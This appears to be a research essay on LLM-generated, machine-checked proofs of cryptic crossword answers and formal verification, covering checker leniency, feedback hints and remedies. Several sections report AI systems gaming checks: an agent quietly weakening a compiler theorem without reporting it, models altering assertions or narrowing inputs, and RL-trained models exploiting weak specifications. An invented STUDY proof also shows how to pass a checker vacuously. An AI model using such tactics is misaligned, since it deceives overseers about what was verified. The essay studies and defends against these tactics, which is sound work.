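The definition, "damaged", still has to be checked. An ordinary crossword would probably not define UNDERMINED so loosely, so a thesaurus or a collection of ordinary crossword answers may well lack the pair. In that case, the language model decides whether the two match. If it applies a strict standard, `is_synonym("damaged", "UNDERMINED", pattern='10')` fails, and so does the whole proof.

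A human solver would readily accept the answer because the wordplay is so strong. The 15 letters of "found ermine deer" contain only six runs of ten letters, and UNDERMINED is the only one that is a word. A lenient synonym test would do no harm here, since no other answer could pass the hidden-word check.

Leniency is much riskier for a clue like "wader woman has on", where the wordplay itself consists of claims about meaning. A test loose enough to accept EG as "woman has" would support EGRET. Andrews and Witteveen describe setting this threshold as "an ongoing challenge". One option is to loosen the standard for the definition when exact checks account for every letter of the answer. Their checker rejects a proof if any assertion fails, so strong evidence on one line can't make up for a doubtful result on another.

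### How small errors combine

Since every assertion must pass, each fallible check is another chance to reject a right answer. Let *r* be the chance that a tool rejects a true claim. If the errors are independent, a proof with *n* true claims fails with probability

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If each of six assertions has a 5% error rate, 26.5% of sound proofs (1 − 0.95⁶) would fail on a given attempt, before any rewrite.

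| Chance of rejecting a true claim | 3 claims | 6 claims | 10 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 26.5% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 46.9% | 65.1% |

Exact checks don't count towards *n*. The proof of DELVE has seven assertions, but Python checks three of them exactly, so with a 5% error rate on each of the other four, the proof's chance of failing is 18.5%, not 30.2%. Splitting a proof into more lines therefore doesn't raise its chance of failing if the extra lines are string operations.

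Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a clue with one obscure word often has another. For proofs with six claims, the share of sound proofs that fail would range from 5%, if the errors always occurred together, to 30%, if they never did.

Requiring every assertion to pass makes wrong proofs less likely to succeed, and the effect is larger when a proof contains more false claims. Suppose a tool accepts every true claim and 20% of false ones. A proof with one false claim passes 20% of the time. A proof with two passes 4% of the time if the tool's errors are independent. If the same language model judges both claims and tends to make the same mistake about them, the rate could be as high as 20%.

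A stricter test accepts fewer false claims but also rejects more true ones. For example, a strict synonym test might reject 15% of true pairs and accept 5% of false ones, while a lenient test might reject 3% and accept 25%. A sound proof with three synonym claims would then pass the strict test 61% of the time and the lenient one 91% of the time. If one of the three claims is false, the proof would pass 3.6% of the time under the strict test and 23.5% under the lenient one. When a system proposes 20 answers to each clue, most of them are wrong, so the strict test may be the better choice. The lenient test may be better if most candidates are right.

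Andrews and Witteveen suggest that their system may have done worse on easy clues because it accepted invalid proofs and so replaced good guesses with wrong answers. On clues from the newspapers' "Quick" puzzles, the most common candidate was right 55.3% of the time, while the full system scored 46.7%. The evidence is thin, since the percentages imply that the full system was tested on only about 15 such clues.

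A designer can measure the error rates of a single check directly. Andrews and Witteveen trained their explanation model on about 16,800 annotated clues, each with its definition marked, and each clue supplies a true pair for the synonym test. Running the test on 400 of these pairs would estimate a 5% rejection rate to within about two percentage points. False pairs must be chosen more carefully, because a random one such as "wader" and TABLE is too easy to reject. Claims from failed explanations, such as EG for "woman has", are closer to the pairs the test will check in use.

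## Turning failed assertions into hints for a rewrite

An assertion needs only true or false from its check function, which is enough to reject a proof but gives the formaliser little help in repairing it. Andrews and Witteveen therefore made their check functions also record near misses, which are claims similar to the failed one that would have passed. The checker adds these to the error message as hints. The prompt describes each function as a simple test, so the formaliser sees the near misses only when a claim fails.

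### Recording near misses

For an abbreviation, finding near misses takes a second look-up in the opposite direction. The function first looks for RA among the short forms of "an Artist". If RA isn't there, the function looks up RA itself and collects every phrase it can stand for. A minimal version could look like this:

```python
def is_abbreviation(phrase, letters):
    if letters in short_forms.get(phrase, []):
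        return True
    near_misses.extend(phrases_for.get(letters, []))
    return False
```

`short_forms` lists the abbreviations of each phrase, and `phrases_for` lists the phrases for each abbreviation. The function still returns `False`, so a near miss can't change the verdict. The checker should empty `near_misses` before each assertion, or a message about one assertion could include near misses from another.

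For indicators, the function needs two searches, one that keeps the action and tries shorter parts of the phrase, and one that keeps the phrase and tries the other eight actions. Comparisons between strings don't call a function, so the checker has to write those messages itself, for example by printing the value of each side.

### Three published hints

*Proving that Cryptic Crossword Clue Answers are Correct* prints three error messages with their hints:

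| Failed claim | Hint | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| RA is short for "an Artist" | RA is short for artist, artillery, Royal Artillery, gunners and painter | drop "an" |
| "goes crazy" signals an anagram | "crazy" does | shorten the phrase to "crazy" |
| "worked" signals a homophone | it may signal an anagram | change the action, and perhaps the wordplay |

In the first two cases the formaliser copied one word too many from the clue. Dropping "an" is harmless, but if "goes" is dropped it should have some other role in the clue, which the checker doesn't require.

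The third repair depends on the wordplay in the informal explanation. If "worked" was already explained as a sign of an anagram, the formaliser used the wrong label, and only the label has to change. If the explanation was based on two words sounding alike, switching to an anagram changes the wordplay, so the new proof needs letters that rearrange into the right word.

The messages are followed by an instruction to re-implement the solution, "taking care to fix each of the problems identified", and return the whole function. A complete function is easy to check from scratch, and the formaliser can adjust several lines that depend on each other, but it can also change lines that had already passed. The instruction also permits changes to the note at the top of the function, which contains the definition and the informal explanation, so a rewrite can alter the reasoning as well as its translation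 into code.

### Correcting the claim about "up"

The wrong label for "up" in the proof of EXAMPLE ("Cut up over politician on the French case") is a published failure, and Andrews and Witteveen also print the hint for it. The informal explanation contains `(AXE)< (cut, <up)`, in which `<` marks a reversal. The formaliser's second line, put into the form that the prompt describes, was `assert action_type("up", Action.INITIALS)`. That contradicts the explanation, and it also contradicts the next line, which reverses AXE. The error message reports that "up" does not suggest initials and could be `REVERSE`. The formaliser has to change one word:

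```python
assert action_type("up", Action.REVERSE)
```

This is close to the ideal case for a hint. The explanation contained the right idea and the code already implemented it, so the hint only made a label match them.

The check behind the hint doesn't account for the direction of the answer. "Up" signals a reversal only in down clues, but `action_type` receives only a phrase and an action, so it would presumably suggest `REVERSE` for an across clue too. Passing the direction to the function as a third input would prevent this.

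The printed proof also has a faulty assertion that always passes, so it never produces a hint. The line that should join the pieces is `assert "EXA"+"MP"+"LE"`, without `== "EXAMPLE"` at the end, and Python treats any non-empty text as true.

### How much the feedback reveals

The same failure can produce messages with very different amounts of detail. Each row below adds to the one before it.

| Level | Message about "up" | Left for the formaliser to work out |
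|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The proof failed. | where the fault is |
| Location | The second assertion failed. | what is wrong with it |
| Reason | "Up" does not signal taking initial letters. | what "up" does signal |
| Remedy | "Up" could signal a reversal. | whether a reversal fits the clue |

Each line of a crossword proof makes one small claim, so knowing which line failed is almost enough to know why. Knowing the location is less helpful in program verification, where one failed condition can have many causes. A verification tool may give the reason as a counterexample, a specific case in which the claim is false.

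Andrews and Witteveen do not publish a comparison of their system with and without hints. The evidence on how much detail helps comes mostly from program verification.

### Locations and reasons

Even a hint that gives only a location can help a great deal. *LAUREL* (Mugnier, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) works with Dafny, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove automatically that code meets its specification. The verifier sometimes cannot prove a true statement until a programmer adds an intermediate step, also called an assertion. Dafny proves such an assertion for all inputs instead of running it.

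Language models given the failing code and the error message often put the new assertion in the wrong place. LAUREL infers from the error message where the assertion should go and marks the place with a placeholder. With ten attempts, this raised the success rate at least sixfold. Adding similar assertions from the same codebase improved it by up to another 30%, and the full tool produced 82 of 145 missing assertions (56.6%). The simpler prompt already included the error message, so the gain from the placeholder came from interpreting that message for the model.

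Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, gave models detailed reasons for their errors. A loop invariant is a statement that holds before a loop starts and after every pass. In their example, a variable *a* starts at 0, and each of *m* passes adds or subtracts 1. The task is to prove that *a* ends between −*m* and *m*. A counter *j* starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each pass, so *a* always lies between −(*j* − 1) and *j* − 1.

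GPT-4o found that invariant but left out the condition that *j* never exceeds *m* + 1. Without this limit, the verifier can't rule out a larger *j* when the loop ends, so it can't prove the bound on *a*. When told only that the invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced the useful one with the goal, −*m* ≤ *a* ≤ *m*. The goal is true but doesn't work as an invariant, because it doesn't rule out a pass that starts with *a* equal to *m* and raises it to *m* + 1.

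Li and colleagues' tool, LORIS, asks the model to write out its proof step by step. A separate session translates each step into a logical implication, and a solver tests every implication by itself. Here the solver found that *j* > *m* does not imply *j* = *m* + 1. The resulting message identifies four things:

- the condition the model was trying to prove;
- the step that went wrong;
- the faulty implication or assumption;
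- whether the step used an unsupported assumption or drew a conclusion that doesn't follow.

The message showed the gap in the argument but did not supply the missing limit on *j*. The model added the limit and kept its other invariants.

Li and colleagues ran LORIS five times on each of 460 C programs. With GPT-4.1, it succeeded in 93.1% of runs, compared with 84.6% and 84.9% for two other tools that return counterexamples. Those tools also combine fragments from several answers, so the difference in feedback may not explain the whole gap. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, LORIS succeeded in 81.9% of runs, slightly below the 82.6% for one of the other tools. LORIS's more detailed feedback also required more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A successful GPT-4.1 run used about 11,000 tokens, compared with roughly 5,100 and 2,800 for the other tools.

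GPT-4.1 solved 445 programs at least once, 140 of them only after feedback. Its first attempt at each of those 140 failed in all five runs, so extra tries alone are unlikely to explain the gain.

The feedback was sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues inspected 108 translated steps by hand and judged 90 of them (83.3%) correct. A bad translation can waste a round, but it can't get a wrong invariant accepted, because a separate verifier, Frama-C, makes the final decision. Frama-C also catches bad responses to good feedback. In one program, the model reacted to a failed invariant by deleting it or by weakening it until it was easy to prove but useless for the goal, and Frama-C rejected the result.

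### Feedback on whole proofs

In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, five models tried to prove that the two programs in each of 200 pairs behave alike. The share of proofs that passed rose from 56.4% without feedback to 79.7% with checks and feedback. Opus-5.5 improved most, from 54.5% to 97.5%, and GPT-6-Luna rose from 40.5% to 73.5%.

These gains include more than the effect of error messages. In the assisted condition, models had up to three chances to correct badly formed output. They could also replace unproved assumptions with smaller proofs, and the result counted the best of up to three complete proofs. How often a rejected proof eventually passed depended on what was first wrong with it:

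| First fault | Rejected proofs | Passed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The checker could not parse the output | 170 | 126 (74.1%) |
| A step in the derivation was invalid | 159 | 125 (78.6%) |
| An individual claim failed its check | 61 | 35 (57.4%) |
| The proof had the wrong goal | 46 | 17 (37.0%) |

The models repaired badly formed output and invalid steps more often than failed claims. This fits the idea that feedback helps a model correct how it expresses an argument more than it helps the model find a missing one. The difference could also arise because more of the failed claims came from harder tasks.

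The counts also imply that about 70 proofs that passed at first had no passing version at the end. This is probably because the system inserts the smaller proofs before checking them, so an expansion can break a sound proof. Saving every version that passes would avoid this loss.

A model's pass rate could rise without the model proving more itself, because the solver cvc5 can confirm assumptions that the model leaves unproved. Even with assistance, such assumptions covered 76.4% of the program statements in GPT-6-Luna's accepted proofs. For GLM-5.3, the share fell from 77.4% to 23.2%.

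### When more feedback helps less

In *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, Medley and Manolios (2026) isolated the effect of detail more carefully. A termination proof shows that a function can't run forever. The model has to find a measure, a quantity that falls every time the function calls itself but can't fall forever. One of their functions triples *a* and doubles *b* while *a* is positive and smaller than *b*. Each call multiplies the ratio *b*/*a* by two-thirds, and gpt-oss-120b found a measure based on 3*b*/*a*, rounded down.

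Medley and Manolios compared four levels of feedback, each containing everything in the previous one:

- nothing;
- the last attempt;
- the last attempt, with any errors that stopped the prover from reading or accepting the measure;
- all of that, plus a counterexample or the prover's diagnosis when the proof failed.

They also tested whether it helped to include the history of earlier attempts. Two models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, had 30 minutes for each problem.

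The most detailed level of feedback worked best for both models, but only without the history. For gpt-oss-120b, giving no feedback was among the four best arrangements, ahead of some that provided more information. Repeated attempts can evidently achieve a lot without any explanation, so a study of hints needs a comparison group that retries without hints. Medley and Manolios also found that showing the model the prover's full output, as a human user would see it, worked less well than their more limited messages.

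Giving the model a reason for a failure doesn't guarantee a useful response either. On hard problems, gpt-oss-120b sometimes used up its text limit on minor variations. In one case it changed a constant from 3121 to 3122 to 3123 and so on, writing each time that the formula failed for *y* = 1.

The paper's main reported gain, solving 39% more problems than the best model alone, came instead from using the prover's built-in analysis to split each function into separate loops for the model to handle.

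### Keeping lessons from past failures

Most hints are discarded once the proof passes, but in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts diagnose failures and use them to write procedures for later tasks. In one failure, the model's specification for a function that splits text at whitespace included only four of the 29 characters that Python counts as whitespace. Under the new guidance, a model should pin the version of the library it relies on, compare the complete set of characters and test the boundary cases. The guidance describes the evidence the next specification needs without giving the answer to a particular task.

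The benefit of the guidance remains uncertain. In an early comparison with 372 attempts per condition, the success rate was 83.9% with the guidance and 72.6% without it, but the two sets of attempts also differed in other ways. Zhai and colleagues then ran a controlled test on 31 programs in which familiar operators had new meanings, so that a minus sign might mean addition. All models received the full acceptance rules. One group also received generic advice, and another received stored guidance of the same length. The table shows how many programs each model specified and proved successfully.

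| Model | Rules only | Rules and generic advice | Rules and stored guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17 | 18 | 16 |

Any of these differences could be due to chance. Longer guidance can also use up a limited budget. DeepSeek reached its spending limit in 23 of the 31 trials with stored guidance, compared with 14 in each of the other groups.

### How a hint can help a wrong answer

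The main objection to detailed hints is that they may help a model justify a wrong answer. The studies of equivalence and termination can't settle this, because every pair of programs in the first was equivalent and every function in the second terminated. Any proof that passed therefore proved something true. In a crossword system, however, most candidate answers are wrong and some checks are lenient, so a proof that passes may support a wrong answer.

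Andrews and Witteveen print a failed proof that shows the danger of hints that supply a remedy. The clue is "rudeness about son's computer language (4)", and the answer is LISP, formed by putting LIP ("rudeness") around S ("son"). For the wrong answer RUDE, the formaliser made four claims: RUDE can mean "rudeness", S is short for "son", ASS can mean "assistant", and RUD joined to ASS spells RUDE. The last two fail. If the checker supplied the hints that ASS can mean "donkey" and that RUD needs an E, the formaliser could write `is_synonym("donkey", "ASS")` and `"RUD" + "E" == "RUDE"`, and every line would probably pass. Yet the clue doesn't mention a donkey, nothing in it accounts for the E, and the S plays no part in the answer.

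In Chatterjee's ERNE trace, a real model took this kind of shortcut when it replaced "position" with "North-East" after reading the list of meanings for NE. A hint that lists the accepted phrases makes an abbreviation check much easier to pass, because the model can copy any true claim from the message instead of having to find one that fits the clue.

A model can still pass a strict logical check if it can change the claim being checked. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes restricted a loop's input to zero or negative numbers, for which the loop never ran. The prover accepted the narrower claim, which was true, but a separate test of input coverage rejected it.

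### Limits on what a hint may supply

A safe hint corrects the way a proof expresses a claim and leaves the formaliser to find any missing evidence. For crosswords, that suggests the following rules:

1. Suggest a phrase only if it appears in the clue. For CAMERA, the list for RA would shrink to "artist". For ERNE, "North-East" would not appear, and the message would say only that "position" is not an accepted meaning of NE.
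2. Suggest another action only if the proof already performs it. The checker can offer `REVERSE` for "up" because the next line reverses AXE. It should offer `ANAGRAM` for "worked" only if the proof already rearranges some letters.
3. Don't supply new synonyms or letters. For RUDE, the checker can report that RUD and ASS join to give RUDASS. If a proof of EXAMPLE joins only EXA and MP, the checker can also point out that an earlier line has established LE, because that evidence is already in the proof.
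4. Keep the clue, the answer and the informal explanation fixed during a rewrite. If the formaliser wants different wordplay, the system should treat it as a new explanation and record it separately.
5. Let the formaliser give up. An instruction to fix every problem assumes that every problem has a fix, and Andrews and Witteveen occasionally saw a rewrite that merely asserted that the failed claim was false. The formaliser should be able to report that the clue doesn't support the explanation.

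Under these rules, the message about NE might read: "'Position' is not an accepted meaning of NE. Find words in the clue that justify NE, or withdraw this explanation." Like Zhai and colleagues' guidance on whitespace, this message states what evidence is missing without providing it. Medley and Manolios's results suggest sending only the latest set of messages, though that may vary between models.

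The restrictions will exclude some right answers. If a clue uses "gunner" for RA and the list contains only "gunners", an exact comparison would hide the useful suggestion. Matching singular and plural forms would restore it without letting in phrases such as "North-East". A true synonym that is missing from every source is harder to accommodate, because any hint that supplied a substitute could also supply one for a wrong answer.

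## How a wrong proof can pass, and how to close the gaps

A proof passes when none of its assertions fails, so a program with no assertions also passes. Andrews and Witteveen list four gaps of this kind that their checker does not fully cover. A fifth gap is that a proof can pass without using every word of the clue. In *Proving that Cryptic Crossword Clue Answers are Correct*, for example, no line in the proof of CAMERA accounts for "with an". The table shows how each gap could help a proof pass for EGRET, the wrong answer to "wader woman has on".

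| Gap | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Only comments | `"""EG (woman has) + RET (on)"""` | require assertions |
| A branch skips the assertions | `if answer == "HERON": assert is_synonym("on", "RET")` | refuse branches |
| A failed claim becomes its opposite | `assert is_synonym("woman has", "EG") == False` | accept only positive claims |
| Lines don't support one another | `assert is_synonym("woman", "HER")`, then `assert "EG" + "RET" == "EGRET"` | build each line from earlier results |
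| Clue words have no role | `assert is_synonym("wader", "EGRET")` and nothing about "woman has on" | account for every word |

The first gap arises because Python accepts a function that contains only a docstring (the quoted note that holds the informal explanation), even though a function that contains only `#` comments is a syntax error.

In the second row, the answer is EGRET, so a checker that runs the function never reaches the assertion. A checker that reads only the top level of the syntax tree also misses it. Crossword proofs don't need branches, loops, early returns or code that catches errors, so the checker can reject any proof that contains them. Mathematical scripts sometimes need them, for instance to go through several solutions. For those scripts, the checker can record which assertions ran and give a pass only if they all did.

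### The minimum of two assertions

Andrews and Witteveen partly closed the first gap by requiring at least two assertions. This stops the empty proof, but these two lines meet the requirement:

```python
assert is_synonym("wader", "EGRET", pattern='5')
assert "EG" + "RET" == "EGRET"
```

Both assertions are true, but neither explains why "woman has on" should produce EG and RET. Raising the minimum to three assertions would help little, because a model could add another true but useless one. It would also rule out the sound proof of BLIND, which needs only two.

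An assertion can also count towards the minimum without testing anything. The incomplete join printed in the proof of EXAMPLE, `assert "EXA"+"MP"+"LE"`, is vacuous, meaning it cannot fail. The figure may be abridged, since it also calls `is_action`, a function the prompt does not define.

In a real proof, such a line would disconnect the wordplay from the answer. LUGGAGE is another candidate in the same figure. Once the label for "up" is right, a model could keep the first six lines, which build EXAMPLE, and change only the last one to `is_synonym("case", "LUGGAGE", pattern='7')`. A lenient synonym test might well accept that, and the proof for LUGGAGE would pass.

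### A passing proof of STUDY

Even when every line makes a real comparison, the lines may have nothing to do with each other or with the clue. In the proof of DELVE, `assert "DONE"[:1] == "D"` is true whether or not "done" appears in the clue, and DOG or DRAGON would do just as well. The line before it confirms that "primarily" can signal initial letters, without specifying which word they come from. This invented proof exploits that freedom to support STUDY, another five-letter word for research:

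```python
assert action_type("primarily", Action.INITIALS)
assert "SLEEP"[:1] == "S"
assert action_type("most of", Action.REMOVE_LAST)
assert "TUDYX"[:-1] == "TUDY"
assert "S" + "TUDY" == "STUDY"
assert is_synonym("research", "STUDY", pattern='5')
```

All six lines should pass. The two claims about indicators also appear in the real proof, any thesaurus should link "study" with "research", and the rest evaluate to true in Python. But SLEEP and TUDYX have no source, and "done" and "magical beings" have no role. The same method would work for any word that fits the definition and the length, so a checker with this gap tests little more than the definition.

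### Weakened statements in formal verification

Formal proof systems reject an argument if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones. A model can still pass by changing the statement it has to prove.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a case in Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a proof of about 7,800 lines that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Part of the plan was to show that a program that runs forever still does so after translation. The usual method is to give each program a supply of "fuel" that falls with every step, then show that whenever the original runs out, the translation does too, even if it started with at least as much fuel. That method fails here because the translation can take fewer steps. One simple function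 call takes three steps in the original and two in the translation.

The agent removed the condition on fuel from the theorem and set the fuel to zero, without reporting the difficulty. A program with no fuel runs out immediately whatever it does, so the new statement was easy to prove, but the proof showed nothing about programs that run forever. The change was discovered only during work on the top-level theorem. The finished proof covers only programs that terminate.

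*LiveFMBench* (2026) gives a cruder example. The task was to prove that every element of an array is zero, but the model changed the assertion to allow 1 as well.

A statement can also be too weak from the start. In a problem from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), paired numbers must have no common factor greater than 1, but GPT-5.3-Codex specified only that they are not both even. The pair 3 and 6 meets that condition, although both are divisible by 3.

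Omissions like this are common. *SWE-Proof* had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications for 500 real software issues, using three verification systems. On average, 56% passed an audit by a panel of language models. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of specifications, was failing to cover everything the issue asked for. For example, if a repair involves three functions and the specification describes only one, the other two are unconstrained. Another 13.1% of specifications ruled out some correct behavior, and 3.9% accepted a buggy version of a function they described.

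High verification rates can hide such omissions. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) re-ran a published method for generating Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 5.3% of those contained any `ensures` clause, the part of a Dafny program that states what its result must satisfy. For the rest, Dafny checked properties such as termination but did not prove that the program did the task. The model was following instructions, since the method's example prompt has no `ensures` clause.

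### Fixing the statement

The first remedy is to keep the statement where the model can't edit it. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, do this for a task with an obvious temptation. A Qwen model, working through OpenAI's Codex tool, tries to make existing Lean proofs shorter and quicker to check, and an easier theorem would usually have a shorter proof. A separate host program guards against this in four ways:

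- It checks that each submission leaves the theorem's statement unchanged.
- It evaluates the proof in its original context, with the same preceding code.
- It rejects the check if that context already defines the theorem, because the proof could then simply cite it.
- It keeps the record of passing checks outside the files the model can write to, and selects the final proof from that record.

The crossword system needs a similar safeguard because the formaliser returns a whole function, including the line that gives the answer, clue and length. The checker should replace that line with its own copy. Otherwise, a rewrite could pass by proving a different answer or using an easier clue.

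A fixed statement is useful only if it is right. This is easy for crosswords, since the clue and the candidate answer exist before the proof does. For software, someone has to write the specification. In *SWE-Proof*, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues unaided, did no better when it wrote its own specifications, and resolved 95.1% when given correct ones. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but the specifications still added 6.9 points over that information alone.

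### A chain from the clue to the answer

The second remedy is to make every piece of the answer come from the clue. One way is to replace separate assertions with functions that check a claim and return the letters it justifies. A proof of DELVE could then look like this:

```python
d     = initials("done", indicator="primarily")
elves = synonym("magical beings", "ELVES")
elve  = remove_last(elves, indicator="most of")
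finish(d + elve, definition="research")
```

The `initials` function checks that "done" is in the clue and that "primarily" can signal initial letters, then returns D. Because one function does both, a proof can't take the letter without checking the indicator. `finish` compares the joined letters with the fixed answer and tests the definition. The checker must also forbid the model from typing letters directly into the join. With these rules, the proof of STUDY fails at its first step because SLEEP isn't in the clue, and a proof of EXAMPLE can't leave out the final comparison.

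The checker can also mark off each clue word as the proof uses it. In the clue for DELVE, "on" would be left over, because it only shows that D goes next to ELVE. In the clue for EXAMPLE, "over" and "on" also only show where the parts go. A rule that every word needs a role would reject both correct answers unless it allowed a short list of joining words. It would also need an exception for clues in which the same words serve as both definition and wordplay.

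This design requires the formaliser to learn more functions, and a clue with an unusual device fails until someone writes a function for that device. The synonym test is also as fallible as before, so a lenient test could still give EGRET a complete chain.

A similar test works in mathematics. *The Model Proposes, the Engines Dispose* (2026) describes Veriframe, a system that accepts a result only if its code establishes the claim. It refused three programs that had computed the right number, because they hard-coded constants they should have derived. With different constants, the same code would have "proved" a false statement about another problem. In total, Veriframe refused 173 of 1,044 results for failing to establish their claims.

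### Rejecting negated and constant assertions

A system that keeps ordinary assertions can at least restrict their form. For crosswords, each assertion could be either a direct call to a check function or a comparison between two pieces of text. This rule excludes `== False`, `not`, `or True` and the incomplete join in EXAMPLE.

Assertions that contain only constants are harder to filter. Both `"A" == "A"` and `"D" + "ELVE" == "DELVE"` are always true, but the first is useless, while the second matters because D and ELVE have support elsewhere in the proof and DELVE is the answer. A filter that checks one line at a time can't detect these connections, so it works best in addition to the chain.

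Vempaty and colleagues use a filter of this sort for Dafny. It requires at least one `ensures` clause that refers to a definition in a separate specification. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds per component, and only 1.9% of the accepted HumanEval programs passed it. A program that fails may still guarantee something meaningful if its condition is written directly into the clause.

Passing the filter doesn't prove much either. In one of the team's examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the `MaxCorrect` condition in its specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies the condition and passes the filter. Every verified program in the team's own system passes the filter, yet 11.48% of them on one set of Rust tasks and 14.82% on another failed hidden tests.

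### Comparing the proof with the request

The remaining remedy is to check that the system proved the claim made in the answer. One method, used in *VerusEval* (2026), is to test whether a specification accepts correct pairs of inputs and outputs and rejects incorrect ones. For example, pairing the list 5, 3, 7 with the output 0 would expose the flaw in `MaxCorrect`. *SWE-Proof* also makes small changes to a correct program and checks whether its specification rejects the altered versions. Across its benchmarks, 211 of 25,457 altered programs still passed verification, although some of those changes affected only details that the specification deliberately left open.

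Examples reveal only the faults that someone has thought to test for. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, compare meanings instead. They describe a sorting specification that requires only an output in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order.

A language model that has just read "sort a list" may assume that the specification describes sorting. In claimcheck, one model therefore translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request. A second model compares the translation with the request, without seeing the specification. In the sorting example, the translation would include the order but nothing about keeping the original items.

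Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements. They scored each method by averaging the share of faithful statements it accepted and the share of faulty ones it flagged. On Dafny, claimcheck scored 93.1%. A single model given both texts scored 84.0%, or 88.9% when it was also given a list of harmless rewordings and common faults.

Most of the improvement came from accepting more faithful statements, which matters less to someone worried about false passes. On Lean, claimcheck flagged 88.4% of the faulty statements, while the single model with the list flagged 95.9%. The advantage over the single model almost disappeared with the strongest judge tested, in a version that also showed the judge the formal statement. The method may be more useful for reducing false alarms than for catching the remaining errors.

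### Training against the checker

Andrews and Witteveen think their formaliser is unlikely to exploit the gaps systematically, because it learns the task only from the prompt. They warn that this would "almost certainly happen" under reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever is rewarded. If a proof passed because of an accidental `== False`, the model would learn to write more of them. It would be especially likely to learn the recipe behind the proof of STUDY, which works for many clues and is much easier than finding real wordplay. Andrews and Witteveen conclude that the checker would have to be "bullet-proof" before reinforcement learning could be used.

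In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write verified Dafny programs. The reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. Tan then removed vulnerable tasks and trained with several rounds of feedback, which raised the pass rate on the cleaned-up tasks from 9.7% to 31.1%.

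Even Lean has had such a gap. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a bug in older versions let one command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had accepted. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, involved this bug. These cases show that a trained model's output can trigger flaws in a mature checker, but they don't show that training taught the model to exploit the bug.

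In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a lenient checker more directly. They trained a small model to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. The policies were simple enough for a program to calculate exactly which facts mattered. The lenient checker rewarded an explanation if the facts it cited were enough to settle the decision, even if some were irrelevant.

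When trained against the lenient checker, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough. Its score from that checker reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact checker instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871. Training against the lenient checker did harm in all ten replication runs, although the amount varied.

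One safeguard is to give no reward for known tricks. *SpecRL* (2026) gives zero reward to specifications that are always true or that apply to no input, and to submissions that alter the program or assume what they should prove. Without this rule, an empty specification that verifies can receive a higher reward than a meaningful one that fails, so the model may learn to write empty ones.

Such a rule covers only the tricks that someone has already noticed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore proposes fuzzing the checker before training begins, which means running it on many generated test cases. Arunkumar and colleagues also audit their checker in advance. They give it pairs of explanations of known quality and count how often it prefers the worse one, counting a tie as half an error. The lenient checker had an error rate of 20.8%. A checker that looked only at the final decision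 had an error rate of 50.4%, about the same as chance. For crosswords, one such pair could be the proofs of DELVE and STUDY, both of which would pass a checker that tests each line separately.

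## How many rewrites are worth allowing

Andrews and Witteveen allow five rewrites in *Proving that Cryptic Crossword Clue Answers are Correct* and only two in their 2025 system, without giving a reason. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits in most earlier work as fixed and often arbitrary.

Explanations that never pass account for much of the computation because they use every rewrite. With 20 distinct candidates and ten explanations for each, the system may have to try 200 explanations for a single clue. If none passes, it calls the formaliser 600 times with a limit of two rewrites and 1,200 times with a limit of five. At about five seconds per call, this would take 50 or 100 minutes per clue if the calls ran one after another. Each extra rewrite also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Money was a smaller concern, since Andrews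 and Witteveen spent less than $100 on Gemini for the whole 2025 paper.

### What each repair added

Kiecker and colleagues measured the benefit of each extra rewrite, which they call a repair. They ran five programming tools, one of them in two versions, with up to ten repairs per task. They tested each set-up with three low-cost models: Gemma-4 (31B), Qwen3.5 (27B) and gpt-4o-mini. The table shows how much each of the first five repairs raised the number of completed tasks, averaged over the models. Gains are relative to the previous step, so going from 20% of tasks to 22% counts as a 10% gain.

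| Set-up | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Reached after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat loop (writing tests) | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 71% |
| INTERVENOR (writing code) | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 95% |
| CASCADE (writing tests) | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 96% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 99% |
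| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 95% |
| LDB (translating code) | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 98% |

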